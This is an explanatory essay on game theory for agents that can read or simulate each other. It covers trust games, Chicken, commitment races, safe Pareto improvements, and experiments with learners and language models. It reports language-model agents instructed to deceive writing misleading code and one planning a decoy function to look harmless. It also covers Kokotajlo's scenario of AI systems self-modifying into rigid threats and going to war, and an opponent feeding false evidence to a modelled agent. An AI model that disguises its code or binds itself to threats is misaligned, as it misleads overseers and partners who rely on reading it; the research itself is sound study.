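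With the standard payoffs, a player facing readers this accurate would score more by defecting than by cooperating. Suppose the readers cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate and defect on everyone else, and that a player who decides to defect looks like the other defectors. They would trust him 89% of the time if he cooperated, giving him an average of 2.67 points, and 60% of the time if he defected, giving him about 3.4. These readers also fail to meet Gauthier's condition that cooperators must succeed with one another at least twice as often as others exploit them. Reading this accurate could still help people who can choose their partners, as in Frank's model.

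Later experiments have had mixed results. In 2012 David DeSteno and colleagues had pairs of strangers talk for five minutes, either face to face or by online chat, before a game in which each could give the other money. Those who had met in person predicted their partner's choice more accurately. Four gestures together went with less generous behaviour: leaning back, crossing the arms, touching the hands and touching the face. People also trusted a robot less when it made these gestures, so the gestures can reduce trust even with no intention behind them. But when Joseph Manson and colleagues tested the same gestures in 2013, after conversations in groups of three students, the gestures predicted neither defection nor people's guesses about it. The students predicted one another's choices no better than chance.

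The students in Manson's experiment hadn't known that a game would follow, while Frank's participants had. In 2016 Adam Sparks and colleagues again found that people predicted each other's choices better than chance after meeting face to face, when they knew about the game in advance. One possible reason is that people reveal a present intention more than a lasting character, and they can't have an intention about a game they haven't heard of. A 2007 experiment by Jan Verplaetse and colleagues fits this explanation, since viewers could tell cooperators from defectors in photographs taken at the moment of decision but not in other photographs of the same people.

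Higher stakes don't seem to make people much easier to read. Michèle Belot and colleagues (2012) showed viewers a television programme in which contestants talked to each other and then played a prisoner's dilemma for money. On average, viewers rated the chance of cooperation only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who went on to cooperate than for those who defected. Some of their success came from what contestants said, because those who volunteered a promise to cooperate were more likely to cooperate.

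## Who gains when only one side can read the other

Often only one side can read the other. A customer may be able to test a company's software before relying on it, while the software gets no information about the customer. Being readable can help or harm the company, depending on the game.

### An investor who can test the trustee's program

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, work through a trust game. An investor has $100,000 in savings, and a trustee offers her a program to manage the money. If she invests and the program cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, the trustee takes everything. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with hers first, are these:

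| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Investor trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Investor walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the investor can't read the trustee's program and might invest, he does best to submit one that defects, so she walks out and both get 0. Now suppose she can run the program beforehand, at no cost, to see what it will do. She invests only if it will cooperate. A program that cooperates earns the trustee 25 and one that defects earns him nothing, so he submits one that cooperates and both gain 25. Parfit's hitchhiker gains in the same way from sincerely intending to pay, because the driver can see his intention.

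Reading usually takes effort, however. Suppose the investor has to pay a programmer $7,000 to run the test. If she always paid, the trustee would always submit an honest program and she could save the money by trusting him blindly, but if she always did that, he would submit a dishonest one. In equilibrium, she tests the program five times out of six and otherwise trusts him blindly. A dishonest program then earns the trustee 150/6 = 25 on average, the same as an honest one. He submits a dishonest one 7% of the time, so blind trust loses her an extra 0.07 × 100 = 7 on average, which equals the price of the test. He averages 25 and she averages 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25.

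A cheaper test makes the trustee more honest, but it doesn't lead the investor to test more often, because she still has to test five times out of six to keep him indifferent. If the test costs $2,000, he submits a dishonest program only 2% of the time and she averages 22.5. If it costs more than $20,000, this equilibrium disappears. Whatever the test costs, there is also an equilibrium in which she walks out, because if she expects a dishonest program, she won't pay to confirm it.

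Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if one of them could commit to a move in advance. In such games, apart from some with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before, provided that simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. They assume that the program can't tell a test from the real game and that the trustee runs the code he showed, since showing it would gain him nothing if he could change it afterwards.

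If a reader always makes her best reply, the other player can choose her move through his choice of policy. He gains from being readable if his best policy, given how she would reply to each, brings him more than he would otherwise get. In the trust game he gets 25 instead of 0. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma he gains nothing, because a reader who makes her best reply will defect whatever he does. To reward his cooperation, she would need a conditional policy like FairBot's.

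This calculation leaves out the reader's own payoff. She gains from reading her opponent in the trust game, but in other games she would be better off without that ability.

### Chicken against a reader

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
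|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can read the other, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and gets an average payoff of −0.1.

Suppose one driver is a program that never swerves, and the other driver can read it. She gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if she goes straight, so she swerves and the program gets 1. The program wins because she can see that nothing she does will change its move. The same visible inflexibility protects Parfit's islander, who ignores threats, and lets the extortioner profit in repeated play. But a program that always swerves, like a careful self-driving car that pedestrians know will brake, gets −1 against a reader who goes straight.

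Kovařík and colleagues point out that whether the reader loses depends on what would have happened otherwise. If somebody paid her to read, she would always do so, and the only remaining equilibrium would be the one in which she swerves. That would hurt her if she would otherwise have won, but make no difference if she would have swerved anyway.

They also give a game in which reading is free and optional, yet it leaves the reader worse off than in the only equilibrium without reading. The reader chooses the row, and her payoff is listed first.

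| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If she can't read her opponent's program, he plays Left, which is better for him whatever she does. So she plays Down and gets 2. If she can read his program, he can submit one that plays Right. Her best reply is then Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Refusing to look at this program wouldn't help her, since Up is still her best reply to Right.

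### Commitment races

If both drivers in Chicken submit programs that never swerve, they crash and get −10 each. Each program would have won against a reader.

Suppose each designer has to choose between a stubborn program and one that reads its opponent and makes the best reply. Suppose also that two reading programs both swerve when they meet. A stubborn program gets 1 against a reading program and −10 against another stubborn one. A reading program gets 0 against its own kind and −1 against a stubborn program. These are the payoffs of Chicken, with stubbornness in place of going straight, so the ability to read has only moved the contest from the drivers to their designers. A stubborn program does better than a reading one only if more than 90% of opponents are readers.

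In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what can happen if such agents are free to decide when to commit themselves. He calls agents who care only about the consequences of their actions, and not about how a situation arose, both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. The first to commit can therefore control what the others do.

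"First" here depends on what each agent has learned when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent yields to the commitments it already knows about, so each has a reason to commit before it learns much about the others. Two agents who do this without knowing about each other can commit themselves to a disastrous outcome. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, a well-known formula for a fair division, while the other uses a rival formula. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

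One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose more sensible commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each has an incentive to commit early, when it knows less. Another objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while a program can do so by changing its code. He adds that concern for reputation may restrain powerful AI systems less than it restrains people. He says he isn't certain the problem is big.

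### Ways to avoid the crash

One remedy is for the reader to sometimes go straight against a stubborn program. If she does so with probability y, the program averages (1 − y) − 10y = 1 − 11y, which is negative when y is more than 1/11. At y = 10%, it averages −0.1, so its designer would have done better to submit a program that swerves when she does. Going straight 10% of the time also lowers her own average against a stubborn program from −1 to −1.9, but she should rarely meet one if designers know her policy.

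However, the designers may not know that she will resist. A designer who expected her to yield, or who committed himself before finding out, will have submitted a stubborn program anyway. Her resistance then only causes more crashes. In bargaining, the two sides may also disagree about which demands are unfair enough to resist.

Another proposal is to make commitments binding only after a delay, during which others can see them and their makers can withdraw them. The players then need someone to enforce the delay, and each player may still hold out, hoping the other will withdraw.

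Other remedies keep the conflicting demands but make the clash less harmful. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that matches each country's chance of winning the war. Researchers call such a change a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off, no matter how the players would otherwise have acted, and sometimes leaves somebody better off.

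*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies this to programs that can read each other. In one example, two people each submit a program to agree on a time for them to meet. Slot 1 gives the first person 3 points and the second 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that always chooses the same slot, so both submit programs that always choose their own favourite, and they don't meet.

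A renegotiation program contains a program of this kind as its default. It first works out what would happen if both sides used their defaults. If both programs propose the same outcome, and that outcome is better for both sides, they adopt it. Otherwise each follows its default. Here the two programs could agree on slot 3, which gives each person 1 point instead of 0. Neither person gives up the chance of getting 3 points, because a program that would have yielded to the default still yields.

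DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players always have reason to accept renegotiation at least until each gets a certain minimum payoff. A player's minimum is her lowest payoff among the outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example it is 1 point. In Chicken it is −1, the payoff for yielding, which is much better than −10.

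The players must be sure, among other things, that nobody will punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. They must also be able to read each other's code exactly, so this remedy doesn't help when only one side can read the other's. A player who expects renegotiation to reduce the harm from a clash may also start with a higher demand.

A surrogate goal requires only that the threatener can read the agent. The agent adopts an extra goal, such as preserving a worthless object, and gives in to threats against it as readily as to threats against what it really values. If the threatener can see this, she has no reason to threaten anything else, and if she carries out her threat, she destroys only the object. The agent must really treat the object as valuable, or a threatener who reads the agent well will ignore the object. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals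 and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check only afterwards. They show that in some settings it is computationally hard to decide whether a safe improvement exists.

### Randomising as protection

In matching pennies, no outcome benefits both players. Each player chooses heads or tails. The reader wins a point from the other player if the choices match and loses a point to him if they don't. If neither can read the other, both average 0. If the other player submits a program that makes a definite choice, the reader reads it and wins every time.

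He can protect himself with a program that tosses a coin after she has chosen. Even if she knows every line of its code, she learns only that the odds are even, and her average is 0 again. The odds have to be exactly even for full protection. If the program plays heads 60% of the time, she always chooses heads and averages 0.2.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a reader who learns only the odds of a program's moves from one who also learns which move it will make. In the paper's example, a program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reader who knows only these odds gains no advantage, but one who also knows the move always wins.

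The program therefore needs a source of randomness that the reader can't copy, such as a physical device. If it computes its "random" numbers from a starting value written in its code, the reader can compute them too. If the owner instead tosses a coin and submits a program that always plays heads or one that always plays tails, depending on the result, the reader can see the choice in the code.

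In any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who can be read can at best cancel the harm by randomising. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove that in these games the option to simulate the other player never makes the reader worse off or the other player better off, however much payoff the reader gives up to simulate.

### When randomising destroys trust

The same protection can ruin the trust game. Suppose the investor can learn only how often the trustee's program cooperates. If it cooperates 99% of the time, she will still invest, so the trustee has no reason to make it 100%. He can go as low as 80%, where investing brings her an average of 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0. He then averages 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150 = 50, twice what he gets from a program that always cooperates.

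But she would have paid for the test only to learn that investing brings her nothing. She therefore won't pay for it, he has no reason to submit even a partly honest program, and both get 0 again. Kovařík and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that paid reading of this kind can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the readable player sees the reader's move before making his own.

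It can help if the investor has a good alternative to full trust. In their example, she can choose safer banking arrangements that reduce both the profit and what the program could steal, and the program can't tell which arrangements she has chosen. Her payoff again comes first.

| | Investor walks out | Investor trusts partly | Investor trusts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
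| Program defects | 0, 0 | −25, 25 | −100, 100 |

If she sees that the program cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she does better with partial trust than with full trust. The trustee loses when she does this, so he has a reason not to go below 88%. Full trust then brings her about 5.9 on average, enough to make a $2,000 test worthwhile. In equilibrium, he submits such a program 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. She tests about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without testing. She averages about 3.4 and he about 17.2.

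In other games, hidden randomness makes cooperation possible. Suppose two people can start a business that earns them 100 each. The second puts his share in an account with a four-letter password, which the first could try to guess. If she can learn only that he picks passwords at random, she won't try, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison. His money is safe, so the business goes ahead. If she could predict his choice exactly, she would take the money and leave him with −10, so he would refuse to start the business and neither would earn the 100.

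### Whether to reveal the ability to read

In the trust game, the investor should tell the trustee that she can read his program, because he submits an honest one only if he thinks the chance that she will check it is at least five in six. In Chicken, a driver who can read her opponent's program should hide the ability or credibly give it up. If he knows that she will read his program, he can submit one that never swerves, and she then has to yield.

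In matching pennies, a player who can read her opponent should hide that ability too, but using it will reveal it. The chance of winning twenty rounds in a row by luck is about one in a million, so an opponent who loses that often will suspect something and start choosing by coin toss.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, study when to use such a secret. They quote the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read an opponent's serve and found it harder to hide this than to return the serve. In their model, a target learns in each round whether the state of the world is 0 or 1, and sends a message about it to his own side. A spy, who may be listening, then picks a number between 0 and 1. Her loss is the square of the distance between her number and the state. The target wants her to be wrong, but sending a false message reduces his payoff by c, here 0.2.

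A spy who isn't listening always picks 0.5 and loses 0.25. If a listening spy picks anything else, the target knows from then on that she is listening, and he starts mixing in false messages so that only 60% are true. Her best choice is then 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the message, and she loses 0.24 on average. Once the target knows, listening is therefore worth only 0.01 a round to her, compared with 0.25 in a round where he trusts his line completely.

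A listening spy therefore has a reason to wait. When the target is very suspicious, she sometimes acts on what she hears and sometimes picks one half, as if she had heard nothing. Each time she picks one half, he becomes less suspicious and his messages become more truthful, which makes her more tempted to act on them.

A false message helps him only if somebody is listening, so once he thinks the chance of that is 20% or less, he sends only true messages. A spy who is listening then acts at once, so if she still picks one half, he can be certain that nobody is listening.

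## Designing cooperative agents: what experiments with learning systems and language models show

People designed most of the programs described so far expecting other players to read them, but AI systems usually learn their policies by trying actions and repeating those that bring the most reward. This training can produce an agent that does badly when others read its policy and respond to it as well as to its actions.

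### The careful self-driving car

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues describe a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they behave the same way on both kinds of day. The careful days will probably look better, because the car has fewer accidents and loses only a little time.

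Suppose the manufacturer then puts many careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start to cut in front of them and refuse to give way. Journeys take much longer, and part of the safety benefit disappears. Drivers have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars like this. This effect could not show up in the random trial, because the trial compared the two styles while other drivers' expectations stayed the same.

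Researchers usually model a learning agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next situation depend on the current situation, the agent's act and chance. In a Newcomblike decision process, both can also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. Others don't have to respond rationally to the policy in this model. This suits the car example, since most people probably don't reason well about rare events such as crashes.

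Bell and colleagues treat the car as a variant of Newcomb's problem. These are their rewards for that problem, with driving styles in place of boxes:

| | Others expect careful driving | Others expect aggressive driving |
|---|---|---|
| Careful trip | 5 | 15 |
| Aggressive trip | 0 | 10 |

Whatever other drivers expect, a careful trip earns 5 more than an aggressive one. But their expectations come from the car's policy. If it drives aggressively with probability p, they expect aggressive driving with the same probability, and its average reward is

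p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is therefore to drive aggressively on every trip, which earns 10, compared with 5 for always driving carefully. These figures only illustrate the structure of the problem. On real roads, aggressive driving could easily cause more harm than it avoids.

### Where learners settle

A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward for each act in each situation. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries others to improve its estimates. Suppose such a learner controls the car and nearly always drives aggressively. On an occasional careful trip it earns about 15 instead of 10, so it starts driving carefully more often. Other drivers adjust and its rewards fall, but careful trips still earn 5 more than aggressive ones. It ends up always driving carefully and earning 5.

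Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that it keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and it takes the act with the highest estimate more and more reliably. A policy is ratifiable if every act it ever takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. For example, always driving aggressively isn't ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would earn more from a careful trip. In Newcomb's problem, ordinary training therefore leads to taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.

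The result also applies to a learner that plays against its own copy. In a symmetric game where the opponent always has the same policy as the learner, a policy is ratifiable only if two players using it are in Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner can therefore settle only on defection. It and its copy then get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each by cooperating.

A learner that stops exploring early may stay with a better policy, but only because it never discovers that another act would earn a higher reward. In some games, though, a ratifiable policy is the right one for the agent. If one player's gain is the other's loss and the opponent makes the best reply to the agent's policy, only policies with the best possible worst case are ratifiable. Some value-based learners learn to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability against an opponent who knows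 their policy.

Other learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, while Death predicts the man's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find him. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. One common type of learner takes whichever act looks best, except in a small share of tries when it explores, so it can't choose evenly between the cities. Another type gives each act a probability that rises with its estimated reward. In experiments on a similar problem, it reliably found the right mixture if the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which this type moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it comes close.

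One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. The manufacturer, for example, could compare careful and aggressive fleets over periods long enough for other drivers to adapt. Earlier research found that learners that do this reach the best policy they consider, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this is. They expect most real problems to be only partly Newcomblike, and see more promise in extending existing methods to detect and correct such failures.

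### Learners that can predict each other

Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gave two reinforcement learners the ability to predict each other's moves. They played a one-shot game many times and adjusted their policies after each game. A policy consisted of four probabilities:

- how often the learner predicts its opponent's move before choosing;
- how often it cooperates if it makes no prediction;
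- how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation;
- how often it cooperates after predicting defection.

Each learner had to act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time, which ends the chain of predictions just as ε does for the grounded program. The learners could have learned that program's policy, but those that simply adjusted their policies to raise their own payoffs always learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

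Hutter then started such learners close to the grounded program's policy. They cooperated at first, but began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. A player does slightly better by cooperating outright against an opponent who is almost a grounded program, because copying a predicted defection can cause further defections. The learners therefore predicted less often. This weakened the link between one player's cooperation and the other's, which in turn weakened the reason to cooperate.

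Learners that used LOLA, which takes account of how the other learner will learn, did cooperate. They averaged about 29 points in a version of the game where mutual cooperation was worth 30 and mutual defection 10. Cooperation was most reliable when each learner assumed that the other's next adjustment would be about three times its real size. The two learners usually ended up with different policies. The one with the slightly higher score often defected on the rare occasions it acted without a prediction, while the other was more forgiving.

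In Chicken, the same methods worked much less well. Both players got 30 if they swerved and −30 if they both went straight. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. When one LOLA learner tripled its estimate of the size of its opponent's adjustments and the other used the real size, the first averaged 33 and the second 9.8. When both tripled it, they averaged about 21 each, well below the 30 each would have got if both had swerved. With larger estimates and a simplified version of the method, both could end up going straight, because each expected that going straight would make the other swerve.

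Choosing a learning method can itself become a prisoner's dilemma. In another game, Hutter compared LOLA with a more restrained method called SOS. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but a designer did better by choosing LOLA whichever method the opponent used. All of these results come from very small games in which each learner could calculate exactly how both policies affected the payoffs. A learner facing a large neural network would have to rely on rough estimates.

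### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read an opponent's program without special training for the game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, twelve models received the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The researchers checked the predictions by running the strategies.

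A strategy's name or a programmer's comments could reveal the answer. The researchers therefore made a second version without comments or recognisable strategy names, and a third in which they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows the share of correct predictions for half the models. The first two are reasoning models, and the researchers prompted the others to think step by step.

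| Model | Original code | Strategy names masked | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The other six were GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini, Mistral Small and two larger Qwen 2.5 models. When told to reason step by step, they got between 80% and 84% right on the original code. Without that instruction, Mistral Small got 40% right. All kinds of model were worse at predicting strategies that made random choices. All twelve models came out in 2024 or 2025, so these scores probably understate what newer models can do.

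This level of accuracy could be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a reader predicts an opponent's move correctly with probability a, whatever the move is, and cooperates only if she predicts cooperation. With the standard payoffs, the opponent averages 3a by cooperating and 5(1 − a) + a = 5 − 4a by defecting. He does better by cooperating when a exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, he averages 2.64 by cooperating and 1.48 by defecting.

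However, the strategies in the test came from a public library, and their programmers weren't trying to mislead a language model. The test also asked only about play against an opponent who always cooperates. Tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate with that opponent for ten rounds, so a model could answer every question correctly without distinguishing them.

### Language models as authors of programs

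In the next experiment, pairs of agents using the same model, Kimi K2, wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words, turned it into a program, and wrote a new program after every match, for ten matches in all. Before writing, it could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Its program could also read the opponent's current code during the match.

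The experiments used two games, with ten runs for each pairing. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for taking either coin, but if it is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

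Each agent received one of three instructions. Selfish agents had to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents had to maximise their score as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents also had to maximise their score, and could mislead the opponent, including through how their code looked.

Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally scored highest against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, even though they could use any trick the others used. Selfish agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing.

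Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs by how they responded to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against it and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit its weaknesses, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. Selfish agents combined defence and exploitation. After the first match, fewer than 10% of the responses were unrelated to the opponent's code.

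The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match, then used it less and less, relying mainly on the record of moves. The agents themselves read the code between matches, before writing their next programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many were variants of tit for tat. The researchers call such strategies nearly optimal, but an opponent who knows that the match lasts ten rounds can still gain by defecting in the last one.

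In the Coin Game, the programs mostly became more complex. One deceptive agent noticed its opponent always followed the same simple rule, so it planned a program that would simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move. It also planned a decoy function and misleading comments to make the program look harmless. The finished program simulated the opponent but included neither the decoy nor the comments.

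The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which agents with above-average scores multiplied. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. The researchers suggest that cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, whereas a cooperative program for the Coin Game has to reason about space and time.

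Each kind of agent in these simulations is an instruction to one model, and the same instruction can produce many different programs. The researchers didn't rule out that another program would do better, and they describe the results as approximate equilibria.

In a smaller experiment, two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs without coordinating. They were instructed to cooperate with opponents whose code was similar, which is less fragile than requiring an exact match, as CliqueBot does. Over ten games of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round of mutual cooperation. But the same model wrote both programs from the same instructions. The instructions also suggested a strategy such as tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from comparing code.

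### Inferring an agent's nature from its moves

An agent that can't see its opponent's code may still be able to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator to do this. It values other players' payoffs to the extent that it believes they value payoffs in the same way. If b is its belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, it tries to maximise

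own payoff + b × other player's payoff.

Suppose a player can keep 1 point or give it up so that another player gets 3. A Bayesian Reciprocator gives up the point if 3b is greater than 1, where b is the probability it assigns to the other player being like itself, so it gives when b is more than one third.

It starts with b at one half and divides the rest of its belief among the other types it knows about. Suppose there are two other types, a selfish type that never gives and an altruistic type that always gives, and that players do the opposite of what they intended 2% of the time. The table shows what Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, would believe about Alice after seeing one move.

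| What Bob sees | Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator | Alice is selfish | Alice is altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gives | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| Alice keeps | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| Alice keeps after Bob kept | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Alice gives after Bob kept | 4% | 2% | 94% |

If Alice keeps her point without provocation, she is almost certainly selfish, but if she keeps it after Bob kept his, she may be reciprocating. To tell which, Bob has to work out what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this regress by working out what an outsider would believe after seeing the moves that both players saw, and assuming that the other player believes the same.

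Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of ten in which Bayesian Reciprocators competed with selfish and altruistic players in games whose payoffs changed every time. Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type if each pair played at least three games. When pairs played nine games, they did so as long as players made the wrong move less than 30% of the time. Players who never met the same partner twice could also sustain cooperation if enough of them saw each other's moves. But if everyone saw every move and players misperceived 7.5% or more of them, selfish players took over.

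The Bayesian Reciprocator also competed with standard strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including unconditional defection, tit for tat, a more forgiving version of tit for tat, and an extortionate strategy. Among the standard strategies alone, cooperation broke down when players made the wrong move more than about 10% of the time, but adding the Bayesian Reciprocator sustained cooperation at two to three times that error rate. It became the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested, although unconditional defection still won when games were very short or mistakes very frequent. The standard strategies respond to a defection by fixed rules, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator is more forgiving once it has good evidence that its partner is a cooperator.

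Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claim that this signal of cooperation can't be faked, because an impostor would have to behave like a Bayesian Reciprocator. This is plausible for an impostor who defects early and often, but one who cooperates until the stakes are high enough would have the same record as a Bayesian Reciprocator until then. In the simulations, the Bayesian Reciprocator also knew in advance every type of agent it might meet.

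### Opponents that fit no known type

An agent that considers only a fixed list of opponent types is vulnerable to an opponent who knows the list. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, using agents that reason about each other to different depths. Each agent can model only opponents that reason less deeply than it does, so a deeper reasoner can predict it and feed it false evidence.

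In their example, a sender makes offers to a receiver in twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. The receiver thinks the sender may be one of three types. One makes offers at random, and the other two refuse to go below a minimum share of the money, either a tenth or half. If the sender has a minimum share, the receiver can get better offers by rejecting bad ones. If the offers are random, rejecting them is pointless, so the receiver accepts anything.

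A sender who reasons more deeply takes advantage of this. He starts with a fairly generous offer, which convinces the receiver that he is random, and then makes low offers. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so a long series of low ones is as likely as any other series. The receiver goes on accepting, and the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The defence that Alon and colleagues propose doesn't require the receiver to understand the trick. For each type on its list, the receiver simulates 200 possible series of offers and makes two checks:

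- It compresses the real offers with ordinary file-compression software and compares the result with the simulated ones. A series of nearly identical low offers compresses more than a random series usually does.
- It compares its total earnings with what it would have earned against that type.

If the sender fails either check for a type, the receiver rules out that type for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops using its model and switches to a fallback policy. In this game, it rejects every further offer, like GRIM after a defection. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, it plays for the best result it can guarantee.

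The sender knows about the defence and still pretends to be random, but must vary his offers and pay the receiver a plausible total. In simulations, this narrowed the gap between their incomes. The receiver can still end up worse off, however, because both get nothing once it switches to the fallback. With some settings, it earned less than half as much as it did without the defence. Stricter checks also made it mistake genuinely random senders for impostors, which lowered its earnings.

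### Choices in designing a cooperative agent

These experiments support conditional over unconditional cooperation, though not conclusively. Hutter's learners drifted towards cooperating whatever their opponents did, and then stopped cooperating. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also argues that an agent acting for someone else shouldn't simply be generous, because an agent with access to a person's savings has no right to give them away. The cooperative language-model agents lost only moderately to exploiters, but their instructions allowed them to defend themselves. The experiments didn't include agents told to cooperate with everyone, so they can't show how much this permission helped.

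Being easy to read helps an agent only if others respond well to its policy. DupocBot cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove, but the careful car would do better if other drivers knew less about it. Designers should therefore work out how others would respond to a policy before publishing it. They can't expect to hide a policy by making the code hard to follow, since replacing all the names in the code reduced the best model's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. But the programs in that test were at most 278 lines long, and a large neural network is much harder to read.

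An agent also needs some way to cooperate with partners that work differently. PrudentBot and the grounded program can cooperate despite using different methods, whereas CliqueBot defects on everything but copies of itself. The defence that Alon and colleagues propose could fail in a similar way, because an honest partner of an unfamiliar type may fail its checks as a deceiver would. Their model leaves out this case because it assumes that the agent's only limitation is its depth of reasoning. Making the fallback temporary, or starting it with a warning, would reduce the harm from such mistakes. The language-model experiments provide little evidence about cooperation between different kinds of agent, because the same model wrote both programs in every match.

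Designers also have to decide how the agent will treat unconditional cooperators. The Bayesian Reciprocator values only the payoffs of players it believes are like itself, so it stops giving to an altruist once it recognises one. Each time it doesn't give, it keeps 1 point and the altruist misses out on 3. In private games it takes a long time to tell altruists from its own kind, which protects the altruists for a while. It recognises them sooner when it can watch them give to players known to be selfish. A designer who objects to exploiting altruists could have the agent value their payoffs as well. The agent would then give up the gains from exploiting them, and altruists would have less reason to become conditional cooperators.

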